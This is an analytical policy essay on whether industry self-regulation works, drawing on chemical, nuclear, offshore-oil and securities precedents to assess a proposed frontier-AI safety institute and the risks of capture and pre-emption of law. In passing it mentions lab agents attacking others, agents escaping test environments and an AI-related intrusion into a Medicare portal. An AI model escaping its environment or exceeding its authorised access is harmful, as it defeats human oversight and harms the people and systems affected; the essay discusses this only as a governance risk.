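The chemical makers' trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, started Responsible Care in October 1989 and required every member to adopt it. By the late 1990s about 180 companies had accepted its ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing their waste, for example, but did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. Nash reports in *Industry Codes of Practice* that at first only a consultant who tabulated the results saw how any one company was doing. One of the association's directors described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association said it had never expelled a member.

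The management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether this was enough. They used public records of toxic emissions to follow 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of the same size and line of business.

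The companies in the programme in 1990 tended to be large, well known and dirtier than this comparison predicted. Over the next six years they improved more slowly than companies outside it. This difference was not statistically significant after King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, so they were cautious about claiming that membership did harm, but more confident that it had not helped. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half during the study, so a member could have become much cleaner without any help from the programme.

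### Why comparing members with non-members misleads

A dirty company had more to gain from joining than a clean one. After an accident, it could tell a court that it had followed accepted practice. The public also had more trouble distinguishing a dirty company from its cleaner competitors when it was a member.

Suppose ten dirty companies join a programme and ten clean ones stay out. The members will pollute more than the others even if the programme is helping them. They may also improve faster even if the programme does nothing, because they have not yet made the cheap repairs that the clean companies made years ago. A simple comparison of the two groups can therefore understate or overstate the programme's effect.

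Comparing a self-regulatory programme's participants with non-participants can be very misleading if the two groups' plants differ. An early version of *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, reports that toxic air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 percent a year among participants in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, and by only 2.6 percent a year among non-participants. The programme's apparent success disappears when similar plants are compared.

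To make that comparison, they looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. Dow Chemical, for example, might join because of local pressure over a plant in New Jersey, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme. If plants like the one in Louisiana do better than similar plants whose owners stayed out, the programme is probably the reason.

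*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) examines Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulatory programme, using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. It estimates that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent on average, relative to an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of that decline.

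The exact figure should be treated with some caution because the method assumes that a cleaner process at one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up the company's other plants, which is questionable for a company with a central engineering department. The early version, which covered fewer plants, found an increase of 7 to 9 percent in air pollution per employee in only some of its calculations. Neither version found that Responsible Care reduced pollution on average. A likely explanation is that membership relieved companies of outside pressure without replacing it with pressure from inside the club.

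### Where Responsible Care did better

The same two economists reached a more favourable conclusion about accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies over the same years and found that participation made accidents less likely, again after correcting for who chose to join. The correction depends on the assumption that regulatory pressure over pollution leads a company to join but does not otherwise affect its accidents. But a company under that pressure might also overhaul its safety practices.

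If both results are right, the difference may lie in who suffers the harm. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides on this research, puts losses from accidents in the American chemical industry at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its workers, whereas the neighbours breathe most of the pollution. Companies may have used the club's advice where it saved them money. An AI institute might similarly do more to prevent the theft of a lab's model than to stop the lab's agents from attacking somebody else.

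The association gradually toughened the programme. From 1996 a committee of its board learned which companies were lagging, and some reportedly resigned when colleagues pressed them to do more. In 2000 the board decided to rank members on parts of their performance and circulate the ranking, a step towards INPO's practice. Companies could already volunteer for an outside check, but Nash explains that it established only whether a company had a plan for, say, a chemical spill on the road, not whether the plan worked.

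In October 2002, an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*) that a modern management system had replaced the old codes. Outside certification became compulsory for all participants in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the changes seemed to have had a positive effect. He and two colleagues found that participants had become more likely to have management systems that reduced the toxic chemicals they generated.

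This evidence is weaker than the earlier studies' evidence against the old programme. The association changed its leadership, its codes and how it disciplined members at about the same time as it added inspectors, so it is hard to tell which change mattered. King was also assessing reforms that he says his own research helped bring about.

ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, provides better evidence for outside inspection. To be certified, a company must let an independent auditor check its management system. The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied about 3,700 American facilities and concluded in 2005 that joining the programme improved compliance with government regulations. However, the programme belongs to a standards organisation rather than a group of competitors, so it resembles licensed verification more than peer review.

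Expulsion may also change who joins. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, summarises his and Jennifer Nash's comparison of four trade-association programmes, covering more than 4,000 companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. At least one programme tended to attract dirtier companies, while another tended to attract cleaner ones. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. Lenox thinks this explains the difference, but four programmes are too few to be sure. Customers may have mattered too, since Nash notes that companies in the textile programme tended to supply brands such as Gap and Levi's, which had their own codes of conduct.

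### How much credit INPO deserves

The case for INPO rests on historical evidence. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) gives a detailed history of the institute's early years and judges it a surprising success. Rees calls its method communitarian regulation, in which companies that share a fate develop common standards and hold one another to them. INPO worked on management involvement, shared norms, learning from experience and professionalism. These are the four categories into which Rees sorted the main lessons of Three Mile Island, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*.

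Rees's book shows how INPO might have made plants safer, but he had no similar plants outside INPO to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that the lack of a comparison group is common in concentrated industries, where almost every company joins a programme at once. Anyone judging INPO therefore has to rely mostly on how the whole industry changed.

In the three decades after Three Mile Island, reactors came to spend far more of their time running and had far fewer emergency shutdowns. But several other things happened in that period that would have improved this record even without INPO.

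The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes more government regulation and greater enforcement after the accident, and argues that protesters who had learned to diagnose faults at individual plants also helped create a safety culture. A historical study, *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*, credits the NRC's reforms with helping to make the industry relatively safe. The NRC required better control rooms, training and emergency plans, which overlapped with much of what INPO was asking for.

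Utilities also replaced worn or badly designed equipment, and dozens of newer reactors started up during the 1980s. Devanney attributes much of that decade's rise in output to electricity demand catching up with an industry that had built too many plants. He still gives INPO much of the credit, partly because plants learned to refuel faster.

From the late 1990s, utilities sold almost half of US reactors to companies that competed in wholesale markets. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10 percent increase in operating efficiency, mainly because outages became shorter. INPO reviewed both the reactors that were sold and those that were not, so its reviews cannot explain the difference.

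Finally, about ten reactors closed between 1989 and 1998, several of them after years of trouble. Closing weak plants raises the average even if no other plant improves. If eight plants run 80 percent of the time and two run 50 percent, the average is 74 percent, and closing the weaker two raises it to 80 percent.

INPO may still have achieved a lot. It helped remove Philadelphia Electric's leaders after the troubles at Peach Bottom, and their removal is hard to explain without it. But the industry's overall record cannot show how much of the improvement came from peer review. Hours of operation are also an imperfect measure of safety, because a reactor can run well while a dangerous defect grows.

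### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found a cavity in the reactor's lid. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle, probably for several years, and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding back water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. If the lining had burst, the plant would have had to rely on its emergency cooling.

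The plant had plenty of warning. Acid deposits had built up on the lid, and from 1999 rust particles repeatedly clogged filters in the building. Staff kept changing the filters without tracing the rust to its source. In late 2001 the NRC wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, but the owner persuaded it to wait until February.

INPO teams were visiting every plant about once every two years at the time, but their visits did not lead Davis-Besse to find the leak. NRC inspectors stationed at the plant also missed it. The failure suggests that a team can observe competent crews and read good procedures without asking why a filter is dirty. It also weakens the idea that a second layer of oversight will catch what the first misses, because both sets of inspectors may trust the same managers. An AI review team would be better placed to notice such a problem if it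 traced a few unexplained events to their cause, as the sample criteria for isolation propose.

### The offshore copy of INPO

Oil companies considered copying INPO after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. That August, Michael Morris of American Electric Power told Claims Journal that if drillers had had a strong self-regulatory body, they would have shared lessons about well pressure long before the accident.

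He may have been too optimistic. Four months before the explosion, another rig belonging to the same owner, Transocean, had nearly lost control of a well in the North Sea in similar circumstances. Transocean prepared a warning, but it apparently never reached the Deepwater Horizon's crew. An industry institute could have passed the lesson between companies, but it would also have needed to ensure that each company passed it to its workers.

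The presidential commission recommended in January 2011 that the oil industry create a safety institute to set and enforce standards of excellence for its members. It wanted the institute to be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby, because the lobby had a record of opposing stricter safety rules. The commissioners recognised that oil companies, unlike most utilities, compete with one another, guard their technology and worry about antitrust law.

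The industry opened the Center for Offshore Safety in Houston that year, but made it part of the American Petroleum Institute. The centre publishes guidance, collects incident data and accredits firms that audit companies' safety-management systems. It does not send teams of competitors to grade a rig or have chief executives explain a low grade to their peers. Its members got a forum for sharing lessons and access to accredited auditors, without most of the personal pressure that INPO relies on.

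Government rules again make it hard to judge the results. Federal regulators made safety-management systems compulsory offshore in October 2010 and later required outside audits, so companies would have had to change their practices even without the centre. The comparison with AI is more useful for predicting what competitors will accept. Even after a fatal disaster led the government to suspend all deepwater drilling, oil companies did not let rivals grade them. SAFA's reported plan also leaves out mutual visits, so it looks more like the offshore centre than like INPO.

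### What seems to make these clubs work

King and Lenox give three reasons why INPO may have succeeded where Responsible Care did not: INPO had fewer members, regulation limited competition among them, and the NRC served as what Rees calls a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King's later article adds impartial checks, a direct way to punish members that break the rules, and a forum where members can revise those rules. The table compares three clubs with frontier AI on the conditions that recur most often in this research.

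| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Center for Offshore Safety | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection by people who know the work | Visits by peers and permanent staff | Companies assessed themselves | Accredited firms audit management systems | Partly met |
| Expulsion that hurts | A plant outside INPO can hardly get insurance | No expulsions | A company can leave and keep drilling | Not met |
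| Few, similar members | A few dozen utilities that rarely compete | About 180 varied companies | Competing oil companies, drillers and suppliers | Few, but close rivals |
| Shared reputation | Strong after Three Mile Island | Strong after Bhopal | Strong after the spill | Weak so far |
| A regulator behind the club | Can close a plant | Regulated pollution but did not enforce the codes | Requires audits by law | Weak in the United States, stronger in the EU |

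The table can't show which conditions are essential, because INPO had all of them and the other clubs don't isolate the effect of each one. But it suggests that a shared reputation is not enough. Chemical companies shared a reputation, since polls found that most of the public did not distinguish between them, yet their programme failed to reduce pollution. King and Lenox suggest this is because a club that exists to protect a reputation can try to improve public opinion instead of reducing the underlying danger.

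Inspection would be the easiest condition for frontier developers to meet. Anthropic and OpenAI have already admitted outside evaluators, though not reviewers from a competitor. An institute could still repeat the mistake of Responsible Care's early verifiers by confirming that a lab has a safety framework without checking whether anyone follows it.

Expulsion would be much harder to use against an AI lab, which could still buy computing power, sell its models and insure itself outside the institute. If SAFA's three founders were the only members, expelling one would leave two companies reviewing each other. Without a believable threat of expulsion, the institute might attract a lab that wanted cover for weak safety practice, as Responsible Care attracted polluters. Lenox adds that expulsion deals only with members that shirk, not with companies that never join. The Australian Institute of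 Criminology's *Policing pollution*, a study of the chemical programme, suggests that the willing majority may keep complying only if somebody coerces the minority that would otherwise benefit without complying.

The small number of members is more encouraging. Five or six developers could know one another's practices well, and the largest would have good reason to bear more than their share of the cost, as Dow and DuPont apparently did in the chemical industry. The developers also face similar technical problems. But they compete much more fiercely than utilities do, which probably cancels much of the advantage of a small membership.

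Nash's research gives a further reason to doubt that AI labs share a reputation. She observes that industries with self-regulatory codes tend to sell raw materials to other manufacturers, so the public rarely deals with individual companies and blames them as a group. OpenAI and Anthropic sell directly to the public under their own names, and a customer who loses faith in one can switch to the other. If a major accident did discredit every lab, as Trout expects, they would share a reputation only after the harm the institute was supposed to prevent.

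The most serious gap is the lack of a regulator like the NRC. By 2000, INPO had twice shared its assessment of a plant with the NRC, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered the plant to close. CAISI could not give such an order, and neither the European Commission nor a state lawsuit is a dependable way to make an American lab fix its test environment before its agents escape.

On this evidence, an AI institute founded today would resemble the offshore centre more than INPO. It could probably spread useful lessons among labs that wanted them, but it would be less likely to change a lab that joined for appearances.

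The founders should also decide early how to test whether the institute works. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because federal law required plants to report their emissions whether or not they had joined. AI developers publish no comparable figures, and half a dozen companies would be too few for a statistical study anyway. The institute could instead make comparisons within each lab. It could randomly choose which of a lab's test environments to review this year, then stage the same harmless breach a few months later in both the reviewed and unreviewed ones. If staff responded no faster in the reviewed environments, the reviews would probably not be working.

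## Capture and the pre-emption of binding law

Faster responses by labs to a staged breach after a review would be good evidence that reviews work, but they wouldn't settle two political objections. Critics fear capture, in which firms get the body that inspects them to serve their interests. They also fear pre-emption, in which firms regulate themselves just enough to weaken, delay or prevent a binding law. People often confuse the two, but either can happen without the other. An institute with scrupulous reviewers could still persuade Congress not to legislate, and a captured institute might do little harm if a strict regulator also oversaw the labs.

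### How members could bend the institute

Members could capture the institute through its budget. A lab that supplied a fifth of the institute's income could threaten to stop paying after a harsh report. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes two safeguards against this for the private verifiers that might one day help government examine labs. Developers would pay their fees into a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. An institute could use a similar fund, which would remove any single lab's threat. The cap would help less, because if five labs provide all the income, at least one must provide a fifth or more, and all five would still prefer a small budget.

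Board seats offer a more direct route to capture. The usual safeguard is a majority of independent directors, as at FINRA and in Thomas's July design. But under Thomas's rules a new independent governor needs majority support from the industry governors, so the labs could veto anyone they expected to be strict.

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), shows how much influence firms can gain over the body that regulates them. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers in many popular Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices, from which dealers profit, at a quarter of a dollar or more. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the NASD had seen signs of the problem years earlier and done too little, and that dealers had too much influence over the organization. The NASD had to give outsiders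 more power on its boards. Government supervision worked, but only after the economists had studied public share prices. Outsiders could not study an AI institute's confidential grades in the same way.

Reviewers may also go easy on a company they hope to work for. ARI would restrict job moves between examiners and the developers they examine, and would regularly rotate examiners among developers. These measures suit permanent inspectors better than seconded reviewers, who are valuable partly because they return to their own companies. The institute could have its permanent staff assign the grades, but the labs would probably be the best-paying employers for them too.

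The founders might also write criteria that only describe what they already do, which would put no pressure on anyone. ARI would have a regulator set minimum standards by its own judgement, not by averaging industry practice, and never lower the level of safety when revising them. If one developer demonstrated a stronger precaution, the regulator could require it of everyone. Standards could then rise, but a lab might keep quiet about an expensive new precaution so that it doesn't become compulsory. A simple check on an institute's criteria is whether they have ever made a founder change its practices.

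### The cartel charge and the case against FINRA

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, made the best-known charge of this kind on 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he described the dominant American labs as "a cartel by any other name" that was using fear to win control over everyone else's rules. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them. Cohere competes with these labs and would have little say in a body they founded, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

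His main precedent is the credit-rating industry. In 1975 the SEC designated three agencies whose bond ratings would count under its capital rules, and never published criteria for how others could qualify. The agencies charged the issuers they rated. Gomez says there were still only three 25 years later, and that they then gave top ratings to subprime mortgage securities. This is a serious warning, but it applies more directly to licensed verifiers, which would also charge the companies they judge. His other example is closer to an industry-owned body. European carmakers won an exemption from competition law in 1985 by arguing that cars were complex and safety-critical, so manufacturers needed control over who could sell and service them.

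Gomez would leave the decisions to the public and government, in consultation with industry. *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that Gomez praised President Trump for opposing self-regulation. Two weeks later, Trump signed the White House Accord, which relies on self-regulation.

Hassabis's July proposal partly answers the charge of capture because it would exempt developers of weaker models and put independent experts and open-source representatives on the board. He would rely on industry money because staff and computing power are expensive. That justifies making labs pay but not letting them govern, and a compulsory levy could raise the same money.

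Some conservatives object to the self-regulatory model. In September 2025 an article in the Washington Examiner argued for abolishing FINRA and similar bodies, which it called an "administrative state inside the administrative state". It described FINRA as an opaque private government that uses public powers without answering to voters. Joseph Hoefer, who favours a supervised self-regulatory body for AI, replied in the same publication a year later. He accepts that capture is a greater danger in AI, because FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms and an AI body might begin with a handful. He would therefore stop members from deciding which developers the rules cover, and let a federal supervisor reject or rewrite any binding rule. Hoefer adds that in April 2026 a federal district court rejected a broader challenge to FINRA by Alpine Securities, after FINRA had changed its expulsion rules.

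Most of this critique would not apply to a purely advisory institute, because it could not punish anyone. The critique would apply if a law made membership a condition of compulsory insurance, since expulsion could then put a company out of business.

### How self-regulation can head off a law

The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled pre-emption in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, firms decide how far to reduce their pollution voluntarily, and consumers then decide whether to organise politically. If consumers organise, they and the firms lobby the government, which sets a standard. Because the firms move first, they can cut pollution just enough that organising is not worth the cost to consumers.

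To simplify, suppose that a law would be worth $10 billion to the public and that campaigning for it would cost $4 billion. The public would gain $6 billion, so voluntary measures worth $6 billion would remove its reason to campaign. If the campaign cost $9 billion, measures worth $1 billion would be enough. If it cost more than $10 billion, the firms would not have to offer anything, because the threat of a campaign would not be credible. If campaigning were almost free, the firms would have to offer nearly everything in the law and might as well wait for it.

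This can be a good outcome for the public. In the example, the voluntary measures leave people as well off as the law would after they had paid to campaign for it, and the firms avoid a stricter rule and the cost of fighting it. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett identify conditions under which both sides gain once these political costs are included. They also found that toxic releases fell faster in American states where more people belonged to conservation groups, their measure of the threat of regulation. This supports the idea that a threat makes firms clean up, though states with many conservationists may differ in other ways. It is weaker evidence that the clean-up prevented laws.

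The favourable version of the model fits AI poorly. If the ratings are secret, the public can't judge whether voluntary measures are worth $6 billion or $1 billion, so the confidentiality that helps INPO's reviewers would make a bad bargain harder to spot. The measures also have to last, and a lab can quickly rewrite its safety policy, whereas a factory that has installed cleaner equipment will probably keep it after a bill fails. Some of the people at risk also live abroad and have no vote in the country that would make the law.

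### What the companies asked for

American lobbying over AI also involves federal pre-emption, the separate legal doctrine that federal law can displace state law. Companies could seek this while also using self-regulation to forestall binding law. If Congress passed a mild law that displaced stricter state ones, the labs would face less regulation.

In March 2025 OpenAI proposed a bargain to the White House much like the one in the model. AI companies would cooperate voluntarily with the federal government and in return get relief from state AI laws. The same month, Google asked for federal rules to displace state laws on frontier models. Anthropic opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that House Republicans had put into a budget bill, and in September 2025 it endorsed California's frontier AI law. Meta set up political committees to support state candidates who favoured lighter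 rules.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In November, Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) reported another attempt, which also produced no statute. Trump instead signed an executive order in December that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states whose laws the administration considered onerous.

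By June 2026, OpenAI was offering much more. It asked Congress for compulsory annual audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, with penalties for companies that did not comply. Federal law would then displace state laws on the same frontier risks, but states could still legislate on matters such as protecting children. OpenAI's stated reason was that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, should decide the rules. Under the model, another possible reason is that states had begun to pass frontier laws, so a company that offered only voluntary cooperation could no longer expect to avoid regulation.

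Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body under federal oversight, while Amodei wanted an agency that could block releases. In July, Altman also proposed an American-led international forum to certify companies and countries, according to Axios. Meta opposed any governing body, public or private, as ETV Bharat reported. SAFA's founders first sought federal oversight for it, which counts against the idea that they designed it to keep government out.

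Congress has meanwhile moved towards letting states keep more of their powers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a June draft from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan released a summary, but not the full text, of a revised version that would let stricter state laws survive. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, still objected to a three-year limit on the states, telling a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

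### Whether self-regulation has stopped any laws

The Frontier Model Forum was two years old when California passed its frontier AI law in 2025. New York and Illinois later passed their own. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, had asked him to veto it.

Colorado weakened its AI law in May 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, complained that the replacement dropped many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original law, so the pressure came from litigation rather than from a promise of self-regulation.

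The Accord is the most likely case in Washington of a voluntary scheme taking the place of a law. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, argues that it turned self-regulation into state policy, because no public authority receives the companies' reports or can punish the companies. The timing weakens the claim that the Accord caused federal inaction. Taha, in *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body*, described a president who was already dismissing the warnings as hoaxes and a divided Congress that, two weeks before the signing, had already failed to act.

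By early December no official appeared to have publicly cited the Accord or SAFA as a reason not to legislate. This is weak evidence, because lawmakers can let a bill die without explaining why. In the closest known case, which predates SAFA, the White House reportedly told the labs to agree among themselves before government got involved. That made an industry agreement a condition for federal action, which gave Meta and Nvidia a way to delay such action.

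Pressure for binding law has grown since the Accord. On 10 November Australia announced that it would legislate compulsory security controls, independent evaluations and rapid incident reports for frontier developers. The same day, the government published the recommendations of its review of OpenAI's intrusion into the Medicare portal, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). In the United States, Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring identifies support in both parties for compulsory safety frameworks but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law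 uncertain.

### A substitute for law or a first draft of it

Senator Bernie Sanders stated the critics' conclusion at a safety event in September, CNA reported: "we need binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry". Much of the argument for it comes from ARI, which contends in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each walked back or worked around their own safety commitments over the past two years, and that no outside standard stopped them. The state laws only partly fix this, because a modest framework can satisfy them. An industry body could make lawmakers comfortable with that gap, and if the harm is a catastrophe, they might not get a chance to correct the mistake.

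Supporters of self-regulation can reply that lawmakers need something to copy. Companies were publishing safety frameworks before California required them, and long before that, state legislatures wrote the engineers' boiler code into law. An institute's reviewers could find out which precautions work, and a legislature could then make those compulsory. ARI accepts part of this argument. Its proposed regulator would draw on developers' published commitments and research when revising the minimum standards, but would keep the final decision. But the same history also supports ARI's worry, because the laws that copied the companies' frameworks largely let the companies decide how strict those frameworks should be.

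The founders' behaviour after the institute opened would help to show which account was right.

| What to watch | If it is a substitute for law | If it prepares the way for law |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Members ask lawmakers to wait and see how the institute does | Members support bills that make its criteria compulsory |
| Stricter state laws | Members want a federal law that displaces them | Members accept a federal minimum that states can exceed |
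| Criteria and overall results | The institute keeps both private | The institute publishes enough for lawmakers to use |
| After a threatening bill fails | Budgets shrink and members loosen their commitments | Reviews continue and the criteria become more demanding |

The last of these would be the most revealing, because it would show what the labs do once the threat has gone. An earlier sign could come in 2027, if SAFA launches while Congress is considering the revised FRONTIER Act. Its founders would have to decide whether to support a law that lets states go further. Supporting a bill would not rule out capture, because a large lab may welcome a rule that it already meets and a smaller rival can't afford to meet.
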